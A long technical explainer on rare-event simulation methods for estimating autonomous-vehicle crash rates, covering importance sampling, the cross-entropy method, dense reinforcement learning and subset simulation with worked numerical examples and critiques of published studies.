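Here the sums are over the failures. In the table above, the 204 crashes have an effective sample size of only 9, because four of them account for most of the total weight. A tester who saw this warning would move runs from very tight cut-ins to tight ones.

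The 27 cut-in crashes in the broken test all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 27, the highest possible. The check uses only the failures that the tester found. It is also not independent of the confidence interval, whose relative half-width equals $z\sqrt{1/n_{\text{eff}} - 1/n}$ and therefore shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen in a very simple case. The natural distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails if the value is above 4 or below −3.6. The proposal is the same bell curve shifted to centre on 4. Failures on the low side are five times as common as those on the high side, but the proposal reaches them only about once in 70 trillion runs, so the estimate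 settles at a sixth of the true failure probability. Yet 1,000 runs give an effective sample size of about 180, which most testers would accept.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* fits a proposal distribution automatically. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as bell curves with different centres, and looks for the member $q_\theta$ closest to the failure distribution $q^*$. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\,(q^*(x)/q_\theta(x))$ over the failure distribution. Only $q_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of $\log q_\theta(x)$ over failures. The unknown $\mu$ only scales this average by a constant, so it doesn't affect which $\theta$ is best.

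The tester still needs some failures to average over, and at the start there are none. The solution is to begin with an easier target and tighten it:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with the natural distribution.
2. Score each run by how dangerous it was, for example by its shortest time to collision.
3. Keep the most dangerous few per cent. If that cut-off is already stricter than the definition of failure, keep all the failures instead.
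4. Weight the runs that remain by $p(x)/q(x)$ and choose the parameters that make them most probable. For many families, this just means setting the new average to the weighted average of those runs.
5. Repeat until the cut-off reaches actual failure. Then draw fresh runs from the final proposal and calculate the estimate from them.

Suppose a single number measures danger, this number has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in traffic, and the system fails when it exceeds 14. The failure probability is then $e^{-14}$, or about $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$. If the tester keeps the top 10 per cent of each large batch, the first cut-off is 2.3 and the runs above it average 3.3. The tester draws the next batch from an exponential distribution with mean 3.3. Its top 10 per cent lies above 7.6, which gives a new mean of 8.6. The next cut-off would be 19.8, beyond the failure limit, so the tester uses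 14 and arrives at a mean of 15.

Under this proposal, 39 per cent of runs fail, and the tester needs about 560 runs to reach the precision in the earlier example, compared with 36 million under crude Monte Carlo. The proposal under which only 10 per cent of runs failed needed 270, about half as many, because its weights were constant, while the weights here vary. A high failure rate in testing is therefore a poor measure of a proposal's quality.

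The fitting rule can miss failure modes because the tester calculates the divergence from the runs drawn so far. If the early batches contain tight cut-ins and no stopped lorries, the next proposal moves further towards cut-ins, and stopped lorries become even rarer. The exact divergence should prevent this, since it becomes very large if the proposal nearly leaves out part of the failure distribution.

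One remedy is to fit several proposals at once. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, point out that updates based on one proposal can converge on a single failure mode. Their method adapts a set of proposals and uses their average as the denominator of every weight. In the broken example, a second proposal aimed at stopped lorries could supply half the runs. If one in ten of its runs ended in a lorry crash, the weight of those crashes would fall from 500 to $10^{-5}$, the same as for cut-in crashes, and 270 runs would again be enough. However, this only helps if the adaptation leads at least one proposal to the stopped lorries.

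### Lane changes in 2016

In 2016, Zhao and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose the proposal for the cut-in model they had built from Michigan driving records. They had tuned the proposal by hand in earlier work. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency-braking function modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. They looked for crashes, moderate to fatal injuries, and "conflicts", in which the gap to the other car fell below about 9 metres.

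For conflicts, each of ten fitting rounds used 100 simulated lane changes. The importance-sampling estimate then took 364 runs to reach a relative half-width of 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence, while crude Monte Carlo took 5,900. The two estimates converged to the same value. This check is possible only when the event is common enough to appear in crude Monte Carlo runs.

Zhao and colleagues reported the savings in miles, and these look far larger.

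| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles in the accelerated test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only a factor of 16 in the conflict ratio. The remaining factor of 170 comes from leaving out uneventful driving. The recorded cars drove 7.64 miles for each lane change with a closing gap, whereas a simulated test covered about 70 metres. Crude Monte Carlo on the same cut-in model would also have skipped those miles. If the crash runs were about as long as the conflict runs, importance sampling reduced the number of crash runs needed by a factor of about 70, a larger reduction than for conflicts because crashes are rarer.

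The fitted parameters also show what made the car fail. A conflict depends on distance, so the method shortened the gaps and barely changed the times to collision. For crashes it did the reverse, because the emergency brake reacts to time to collision.

Even in this easy case, with two curves to fit and one kind of crash to find, the proposal can generate fewer cut-ins at the very shortest gaps than traffic does. The inverse gaps in traffic follow a Pareto curve, but the proposal used an exponential curve, which has a thinner tail. The match with crude Monte Carlo suggests that this shortfall mattered little for conflicts.

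### Highway driving with a camera in 2018

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to two complete driving systems. Their simulator reproduced about 2 kilometres of the I-80 highway in Emeryville, California, with five other vehicles around the system under test. One system relied mainly on a laser scanner, and the other was a neural network that turned rendered camera images into driving commands.

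The other drivers were also neural networks, trained to imitate traffic recorded on the same road. A scenario consisted of every vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, plus 404 numbers from the last layer of the network that controlled the other drivers. The proposal could make the surrounding traffic more aggressive by changing those numbers. With around 500 variables, small changes multiply into extreme weights, so the researchers let the average of each of the 404 numbers move by no more than 0.01. This kept the weights manageable and the driving fairly human, but it also limited how far the proposal could move towards crashes.

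Under the fitted proposal, other vehicles boxed in the system under test, and those behind it drove about 20 per cent faster. This proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as crude Monte Carlo. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, fell below a threshold. Because a car is narrower than it is long, many of the events at the strictest thresholds were sideswipes.

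A crude test with 1.3 million runs provides a reference for the laser-scanner system. The table gives dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Crude, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Crude, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
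| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the two strictest thresholds, the cross-entropy estimates have 2.5 and 4.4 times less variance than crude estimates from the same number of runs. At the loosest threshold they have no advantage. O'Kelly and colleagues also used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to fit the proposal before the 100,000 runs in the table. On these figures, a crude test with all 600,000 runs would have been more precise at every threshold. Fitting the proposal could still be worthwhile if a developer reused it on later versions of the system.

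Three of the four cross-entropy estimates are also lower than the reference. The gap at 0.19 is 19 per cent, or about 2.5 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce in a single comparison. For the camera system, the fit used only 20,000 runs, and the cross-entropy estimates were below the crude Monte Carlo estimates at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the estimate was 190 events per million, against 432 for crude Monte Carlo, again a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

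At the next threshold, the camera estimate jumps from 190 to 452 and its standard error from 31 to 135. A few failures with weights around 3 would have this effect. A weight of 3 means the proposal generated those failures only a third as often as ordinary traffic would. The thresholds share the same runs, so the low estimates are not independent evidence, and the camera system has no large reference test. Still, we would expect this pattern from a proposal that samples some failures well and others too rarely.

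### Learning the whole failure region

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent unnoticed underestimates of the failure probability. Their method aims for an upper bound by treating every scenario as a failure unless a test has shown it to be safe.

The method assumes *orthogonal monotonicity* so that a limited number of tests can establish a whole region of safe scenarios. The tester describes each scenario with numbers that grow as it becomes more dangerous, such as closing speed and the inverse of the gap. The assumption is that if the system fails in one scenario, it also fails in any other that is at least as extreme on every number. One safe run therefore clears every scenario that is no more extreme on any number. For example, if the car copes with a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres a second, then under this assumption it must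 also cope with a 25-metre gap closing at 4.

The safe runs together clear a region with a staircase-shaped edge, and everything beyond that edge counts as a possible failure. To estimate the probability of this outer region, the proposal needs a bell curve at each *dominating point*, the most probable scenario in one local part of the region. A staircase-shaped edge has far too many of these points, which lie at its corners. The researchers therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother edge, and shift that edge until the area it marks as safe lies entirely inside the cleared region. An optimiser then finds the most probable point beyond the new edge, removes the part of the outer region that this point covers, and repeats until nothing is left. In a car-following test, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

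The comparison used a two-variable problem with two failure modes and probabilities as low as about $10^{-24}$. A cross-entropy fit with a single bell curve found only one mode and underestimated the true probability by about half, yet its estimated relative error was below 5 per cent over most of the range. A fit with two bell curves performed well, but only because someone had chosen the right number of curves. The new method's upper and lower bounds contained the true value throughout, even though it learned the failure region from the poor single-curve fit's samples.

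The car-following test put the Intelligent Driver Model behind a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every 4 seconds for a minute. Crude Monte Carlo found no crash in 10,000 runs, so there was no true value to compare the estimates with. Other methods without a guarantee gave higher estimates than the simpler methods, and Arief and colleagues infer from this that the simpler methods' estimates were too low.

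The upper bound relies on the monotonicity assumption, and the researchers describe this car-following problem as only close to monotone. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested systems that behaved inconsistently, which suggests that real driving software may be further from monotone. For such a system, one safe run doesn't show that any other run would be safe, so the bound could be too low. The mathematics also assumes that the randomness follows a bell curve or a similar distribution with thin tails. The bound can be far too high if the first batch of runs leaves much of the safe region untested.

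### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

The confidence intervals so far are approximations that become accurate as the number of runs grows, and they rely on the sample variance being close to the true variance. Li and colleagues note that with a handful of tests, importance sampling may not converge to an accurate value. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound that holds for any number of runs and requires no assumption about where the failures lie.

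They begin by mixing the two distributions. The tester draws a share $\alpha$ of the runs from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from the natural distribution. This is a *defensive mixture*, and it ensures that no weight exceeds $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With an equal split, no weight can be above 2, so the weight of 500 in the broken example could not occur. Then, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

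$$\mu \le \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,W$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. The middle term resembles an ordinary confidence interval. The last term allows for failures that the sample may have missed, and it shrinks only as fast as the number of runs grows.

Suppose the tester with the cut-in proposal had used an equal mixture. At 90 per cent confidence, the last term after 270 runs is about 0.05, so the tester could guarantee only that the failure probability is below roughly 5 per cent. That bound is some 80,000 times the upper end of the earlier, apparently precise interval. Reducing the term to $10^{-6}$ takes about 14 million runs. A better proposal can't help much, because $W$ is never less than 1 and more than 7 million runs would still be needed. Crude sampling would support a bound of $10^{-6}$ at the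 same confidence with 2.3 million runs, if none of them failed.

The published tests involve much more common failures. One simulated a car with adaptive cruise control braking behind another car. The researchers calculated which starting conditions should be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then limited its braking to 3. It crashed from 0.845 per cent of those starts. The gap between the importance-sampling bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, while the gap for a standard bound from crude runs shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the other test, a simulated quadrotor drone left its permitted height range in about 1.37 per cent of runs. After a million runs, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38 per cent and the standard bound was 1.43 per cent. The region learned for the drone missed some of the failures, but the bound still held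 because the mixture also drew samples from the natural distribution, which could reach them.

Even with a better inequality, a guarantee would still need millions of runs at a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. For any proposal, all possible scenarios can be divided into a million groups that are equally probable in traffic. The proposal's probabilities for the groups add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of no more than $10^{-6}$ under the proposal. If the system fails in every scenario in that group and in no others, its failure probability is $10^{-6}$, and the proposal finds a failure no faster than crude Monte Carlo. A guarantee from a few hundred runs therefore requires some knowledge of where the system can fail.

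## Importance sampling over whole drives

A cut-in lasts a few seconds, and a few numbers describe it. On a drive of several miles, dozens of other drivers decide what to do many times a minute. If the proposal changes those decisions, each one has its own likelihood ratio, and the weight of the whole drive is the product of them all:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)}$$

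Here $s_t$ stands for the positions and speeds of all the cars at time step $t$, $u_t$ for what the other drivers do next, and $T$ for the number of steps.

### How weights grow with time

Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in 1 per cent of time steps in ordinary traffic, and the proposal raises this to 11 per cent. The ratio is 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, in a step with hard braking and 0.99/0.89, or 1.11, in a step without it. Under the proposal, the ratio averages 1 and its square averages about 1.1. If the steps are independent, these averages multiply, so over 100 steps the ratio for the whole drive still averages 1, but its square averages about $1.1^{100}$, or roughly 14,000.

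A typical 100-step drive under this proposal contains 11 steps of hard braking and has a weight of about 1/22,000,000. More than a third of drives in ordinary traffic have no hard braking, but the proposal generates such a drive only once in 115,000 drives, with a weight of about 42,000.

If a crash depends only on the last few seconds, the extra braking before then doesn't affect the outcome, but its ratios still enter the weight and multiply the average squared weight by about 14,000. The test in the earlier example, with a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, would then need about 4 million runs instead of 270. Crude Monte Carlo needs 30 million, which is about 8 times as many, compared with about 110,000 times as many before. After about 121 steps of this irrelevant braking, importance sampling would need more runs than crude Monte Carlo.

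*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that the variance can grow exponentially even for an agent that only steps left or right around a ring. According to *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), this happens even when the two distributions differ only slightly at each step.

The tester may not be able to see the problem in their own data. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weight is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated runs gave a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, even though the true variance increases with the number of steps. The runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

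### Altering traffic only at critical moments

One remedy is to sample most of the traffic from the natural distribution, because wherever the proposal matches that distribution, the ratio is exactly 1 and adds no variance. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to a simulated highway in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. They first built a natural driving environment from Michigan driving records. Each second, the simulation draws one of 33 manoeuvres for every surrounding car (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations), with the frequencies found in the records for similar situations.

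The altered environment adds four steps each second:

1. For every manoeuvre open to every nearby car, multiply its natural probability by the chance that it leads to a crash with the system under test. Feng and colleagues call this product the *criticality*. The system is a black box, so the crash chance comes from a surrogate model, which combines the Intelligent Driver Model with a standard formula for lane changes.
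2. Add up the criticality of each car's manoeuvres and select the car with the highest total. If no total exceeds a threshold, every car drives normally.
3. Draw the selected car's manoeuvre from a mixture. A share $\varepsilon$ follows the natural distribution, and the rest is proportional to criticality.
4. Record the likelihood ratio for that car at that moment. The product of these ratios is the weight of the run.

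Suppose the selected car's only dangerous manoeuvre is a cut-in with a natural probability of 0.001, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The mixture makes the car cut in about half the time, and the ratio is then 0.002. If the car stays in its lane, the ratio is 2.

Feng and colleagues altered about 6 manoeuvres per mile, out of more than 350 by nearby cars. A 400-metre test would therefore contain only one or two critical moments, so the weights stay manageable. But in the cut-in example the squared ratio averages 2, so ten such moments would multiply the average squared weight by about 1,000, and a 25-kilometre commute would contain about a hundred. Altering only the critical manoeuvres makes the exponent much smaller, but the average squared weight still grows exponentially with the length of the drive.

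A theorem in the same paper splits the variance of a single run's weighted result into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \mu^2 D_{\chi^2}\big(q^*(x_c)\,\|\,q(x_c)\big) + D(x_c\,\|\,x)$$

Here $x_c$ stands for the altered choices. The first part measures how far their distribution is from the ideal one and doesn't depend on the number of unaltered choices. The second part measures how much the chance of a crash still depends on the unaltered choices. If the criticality calculation identifies the wrong moments, this part is large and little of the saving remains. The theorem also assumes that the altered choices are independent of all the others, which is doubtful in traffic, where drivers react to one another.

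The tests used two simulated cars, one that followed the same two formulas as the surrogate and one that used a neural network. For a 90 per cent confidence interval with a relative half-width of 30 per cent, the first needed 87,400 runs instead of 44 million, about 500 times fewer, and the second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. The reduction was larger for the car that the surrogate resembled less, so the reduction doesn't depend on a close match.

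However, when Feng and colleagues repeated the second car's test ten times at each of three values of $\varepsilon$, it needed only 2,270 to 9,400 runs on average. The stopping point may therefore vary widely between repetitions. A tester who stops as soon as the estimated half-width reaches 30 per cent risks stopping before a large weight has appeared.

### The curse-of-rarity theorem

In the 2021 environment, fixed rules chose the critical moments and the same $\varepsilon$ applied to all of them. A neural network might learn better choices, but rare events make learning difficult too. Training adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that improves its results, and estimates this direction, called the *gradient*, by averaging over a batch of examples. When almost all the examples are uneventful, they contribute mostly noise to the estimate.

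Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. Let $Y$ be the gradient from one example $X$, let $B$ be the set of rare, critical examples and let $A$ be all the others. The theorem compares two estimates from the same $n$ examples:

$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\,\mathbf{1}_B(X_i)$$

The estimate $\hat\mu$ replaces the gradient from every uneventful example with zero. The theorem's first assumption is that those gradients cancel out on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y\,\mathbf{1}_A(X)] = 0$. Then both estimates have the same expectation, and $\hat\mu$ never has the higher variance. The second assumption is that critical examples don't produce larger or smaller gradients than others, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2\,\mathbf{1}_B(X)] = \mathbb{E}[Y_k^2]\,P(B)$ for each component $k$ of the gradient. It follows that

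$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu_k) \ge 10^{r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_k), \qquad r = -\log_{10}P(B)$$

Liu and Feng call $r$ the *rarity*. If one example in a million is critical, $r$ is 6 and using all the examples gives at least a million times the variance. They describe this growth as exponential, and it is exponential in $r$, but $10^r$ equals $1/P(B)$, so halving the probability of a critical example only doubles the factor.

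Liu and Feng say that both assumptions mainly simplify the analysis and needn't hold exactly. For the first, it is enough that the uneventful examples contribute far less than the critical ones. They expect the second to hold roughly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random and its gradients have little to do with which examples are critical. That argument weakens as the network learns.

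They also conclude that the variance of $\tilde\mu$ grows exponentially with rarity, provided that the variance of $\hat\mu$ doesn't shrink exponentially. That condition is harder to meet than it looks. If gradients stay about the same size as critical examples become rarer, the second assumption makes the variance of $\hat\mu$ shrink in proportion to $P(B)$, while the variance of $\tilde\mu$ hardly changes. The problem then is that the true gradient also shrinks, until it is too small to distinguish from the noise.

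For example, suppose that every gradient is either +1 or −1. Uneventful examples give each value half the time, critical ones always give +1, and one example in a million is critical. The true average is about $10^{-6}$. Reducing the standard error to that size takes about $10^{12}$ examples, or about $10^6$ if the uneventful gradients are set to zero. Removing this noise doesn't produce more crashes to learn from, so the simulator also has to generate dangerous situations more often.

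### Dense reinforcement learning, step by step

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined the two ideas. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its *policy*, its rule for choosing them. Here the program influences the cars around the system under test and doesn't drive the system itself. At each moment, a calculation like the one from 2021 picks the most threatening nearby car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. The policy, a neural network, then sets the probability that the car carries it out, between 0.001 and 0.999.

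A state is *uncritical* if nothing the other cars do next changes the expected result. For example, a car 100 metres behind in another lane can brake or accelerate without affecting the chance of a crash in the next second. The researchers couldn't calculate this exactly, so they marked states using a criticality measure, which is a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within about a second.

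They then removed the uncritical states from the sequence that the network learns from, joined the critical ones together, and dropped any run without a critical state. The simulation still runs every step. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the system under test to brake. After 2.8 seconds, or 28 uncritical steps, another car changed lanes and the crash followed. In the edited sequence, the cut-in comes immediately before the lane change, so the network can connect the cut-in to the crash much more easily.

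The reward comes directly from the importance weights. The number of runs a test needs depends on the average squared weight of the failures, so the network should make that as small as possible. Let $q_\pi$ be the proposal that the network is learning and $q_b$ the one that generates the training runs. With $w_\pi = p/q_\pi$ and $w_b = p/q_b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,w_\pi^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q_b}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,w_\pi^2\,\frac{q_\pi}{q_b}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{q_b}\big[\mathbf{1}(\text{failure})\,w_\pi w_b\big]$$

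The reward for a run is therefore $-w_\pi w_b$ if it ends in a crash and zero if it doesn't. A crash with a large weight brings a large penalty, because a large weight means the learned proposal generates that crash too rarely. The researchers also rescaled the reward and limited it to between −100 and 100, which caps the penalty for the largest weights.

### Why on-policy training underestimated the crash rate

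In *on-policy* training, the learned proposal also generates the training runs, so $q_b = q_\pi$. A run without a crash receives a reward of zero, the highest possible, so a network can improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. Once it stops generating a type of crash, it receives no penalty for missing that type.

In the stopped-lorry example from the previous section, the proposal generated a lorry crash once in a billion runs, with a weight of 500. On-policy training would give such a crash a penalty of 250,000 before any limit, but the crash would almost never occur. If a separate, fixed proposal generates a lorry crash once in 10,000 runs, the crash's weight under that proposal is 0.005, and the penalty is $500 \times 0.005 = 2.5$. The average penalty per run is the same in both cases, but the fixed proposal generates crashes often enough for the network to train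 on them.

Feng and colleagues encountered the same problem in their experiment. On-policy training produced an environment that underestimated the true crash rate, even though the crash rate in the simulator rose during training, which looked like progress. They switched to *off-policy* training, in which a fixed proposal generates the runs. The proposal gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 0.01 and otherwise followed the natural distribution. The environment trained this way gave the same crash rate as the natural one, within the precision of the tests.

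A fixed proposal prevents the network from losing crashes it could have found, but it doesn't help with crashes that the criticality measure fails to flag. When the measure misses a critical moment, traffic drives normally, so these crashes occur only at their natural rate. If such a crash has a natural probability of $10^{-7}$ per run, there is less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing it in 91,000 runs.

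### Results in simulation

Feng and colleagues first trained a network only to cause crashes, by controlling the eight cars closest to the system under test. The network learned to do this when training discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which used every step, made no progress. If an assumption like the theorem's second one holds, discarding that many steps reduces the variance of the gradient about 140-fold.

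Making crashes more frequent in simulation reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a crash rate, but by a smaller factor. On a two-lane highway with 400-metre runs, reaching a relative half-width of 30 per cent took 190 million runs in the natural environment and 91,000 in the trained environment. The simulated car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the trained environment, compared with a natural rate of $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per run, so crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent. The number of runs fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the importance weights varied. As a result, the same precision took about 290 crashes in the trained environment, compared with 30 using crude Monte Carlo.

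The researchers then tried longer drives. The last column of the table multiplies the number of runs by their length.

| Highway and length of run | Natural runs | Runs in trained environment | Saving | Distance in trained environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times | 36,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 18,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 34,000 km |
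| 3 lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 3 lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 45,000 km |

On three lanes, a run 62 times as long needed only about 2.5 times the total distance, which is the best evidence that the method controls the growth of the weights. This is probably partly because the network can assign a very low probability to an attack. If that probability is 0.001 and the car behaves normally, the ratio is at most about 1.001, compared with 2 in the 2021 example.

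The same environment also worked for a second simulated car without retraining, and reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. In a simulation of a busy German roundabout, the number of runs needed fell from 8.91 million to 3,760.

### A real car in virtual traffic

The researchers also tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware at two test tracks in Michigan, on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so the car could crash repeatedly without damage. The estimates reached a relative half-width of 30 per cent after about 156 runs on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity, compared with 25 million and 21 million for natural traffic. The paper's claim that the method can be 100,000 times faster comes from these tests.

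That figure comes from simpler traffic than the highway simulations used. The full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps per track test, too many for a university group, so the researchers replaced it with randomised versions of standard driving formulas. The test car also received the position of every virtual car by radio instead of detecting traffic with its sensors, so the tests examined planning and control on a real vehicle but not perception.

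To reach the stated precision, the car must have crashed at least 26 times on the highway loop and 24 times at Mcity. That is enough for a rough estimate if the proposal covers every important failure mode, but nobody can drive a real car through 21 million natural runs to check.

### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimates have the same mathematical expectation as estimates from the simulated natural environment. The mathematics supports this, because every manoeuvre possible in that environment remains possible in the altered one. But a single test can still give an estimate that is far too low, as the stopped-lorry example showed.

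The experimental check was also fairly coarse. The researchers did 234 million natural runs on the two-lane highway, which would produce only about 37 crashes at the estimated rate. The 90 per cent interval around that reference rate is roughly plus or minus 27 per cent, so the comparison could easily miss a bias of 10 or 20 per cent. The reference rates for individual crash types are even less precise.

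The definition doesn't mention real roads. The paper separately claims that results from the natural environment can represent real-world safety because the environment comes from recorded driving, but importance sampling can't support that claim. The 2021 environment used only records from highways in daylight on dry surfaces, and it assumed that all the cars choose their manoeuvres independently. If real drivers cut in more sharply in the rain, an unbiased test in that environment would reproduce the environment's error.

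Two results for Autoware show how much the environment matters. The 21 million natural runs at Mcity imply about 1.4 crashes per million runs. In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured one crash every 332 miles for a newer version of Autoware in a simulated Mcity. The two rates would be equal only if a run in the earlier test were less than a metre long. Both results may be correct, because the software and the traffic model both changed, but anyone who quotes either rate should also name the environment.

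There is better evidence that the newer environment is realistic. With human drivers only, Liu and colleagues' simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. However, the simulator uses data on real safety-critical events to keep its crash rate in line with the real one (*TeraSim*, 2025). The match is therefore partly a result of calibration, and it provides little evidence about how people drive around an automated car.

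### Later tests and replication

The 2026 study used a simulated copy of the Mcity test facility, with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The tests exposed a fault that made Autoware stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed it. But the study wasn't a demanding test of a rare-event method, because Autoware crashed often enough that crude Monte Carlo would reach a relative half-width of 30 per cent in about 10,000 simulated miles.

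Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on the track. It passed tests of two basic skills, but they didn't estimate its crash rate. The strongest results therefore come from simple simulated cars, and Autoware is the only complete driving system with a published estimate. Liu and colleagues limit the method to the decisions of a system whose hardware and software otherwise work correctly, so it doesn't cover a crash that begins with an undetected cyclist.

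The 2021 and 2023 environments, the curse-of-rarity theorem and the 2026 tests all come from overlapping teams at the University of Michigan. Researchers there have also begun to train driving software on near misses, according to Michigan Engineering (2026). No independent group appears to have published a replication of the dense-learning results, although the 2023 team released its code and processed data. The most informative replication would test a system with a known failure that the original criticality measure doesn't flag, using a different measure.

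## Reaching a rare crash in stages

In *subset simulation*, also called *multilevel splitting*, the tester starts with runs of ordinary driving, keeps those that came closest to a crash, generates more runs like them, and repeats this until some of the runs crash. Unlike importance sampling, this method doesn't need a proposal distribution or weights to correct for it.

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates the idea with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row come up about once in a million attempts, but one can find that probability without waiting for such a run, by estimating the chance of heads on each toss and multiplying the results.

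In a driving test, a series of ever closer near misses replaces the tosses. Let $F_1$ be the event that the smallest gap to another vehicle falls below some distance, $F_2$ the event that it falls below a shorter one, and so on until $F_K$, a crash. Each event includes the next, so

$$\mu = P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times\cdots\times P(F_K\mid F_{K-1})$$

where $P(F_2\mid F_1)$ is the share of the runs in $F_1$ that are also in $F_2$.

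### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose the failure probability is $10^{-6}$ and the tester uses 1,000 runs per stage:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the natural distribution and give each a *danger score*, here the smallest gap between the system under test and any other vehicle.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them, say 8 metres, becomes the first threshold.
3. From each of these 100 survivors, generate nine similar runs that also come within 8 metres of another vehicle. This brings the total back to 1,000.
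4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new runs. The next thresholds might be 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 metres.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the runs in a stage crash, and multiply that share by 0.1 for each threshold.

If there are five thresholds and a tenth of the runs in the last stage crash, the estimated crash probability is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$. The six stages contain 6,000 runs, of which 5,500 are new simulations because the survivors carry over. Crude Monte Carlo with 6,000 runs would produce 0.006 crashes on average.

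Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, with a relative standard error of $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1\times 1000)}$, or 9.5 per cent. If the six stages were independent, their squared relative errors would add, and the relative error of the product would be $\sqrt{6\times 0.009}$, about 23 per cent. Crude Monte Carlo would need 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

Keeping one run in 1,000 would reduce the number of stages to two, but each stage would depend on a single surviving run. Keeping half the runs would take about 20 stages. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) shows that keeping anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent is about equally efficient.

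### How the survivors multiply

Step 3 is the difficult one because nobody knows in advance which scenarios lead to a gap below 8 metres. The usual solution is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which produces each new run by making a small random change to the previous one.

Suppose a survivor is a cut-in 20 metres ahead with the gap closing at 5 metres a second, and the random change gives 19 metres and 5.2 metres a second. If the new scenario is 80 per cent as common in traffic as the old one, the program accepts it with probability 0.8. If the new scenario is more common, the program always accepts it. The program then simulates the accepted scenario and keeps it only if the smallest gap is still below 8 metres. If the program rejects the new scenario at either step, it counts the old run again. In the long run, scenarios appear in the chain in the same proportions as they do among ordinary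 runs below the threshold, so they need no weights.

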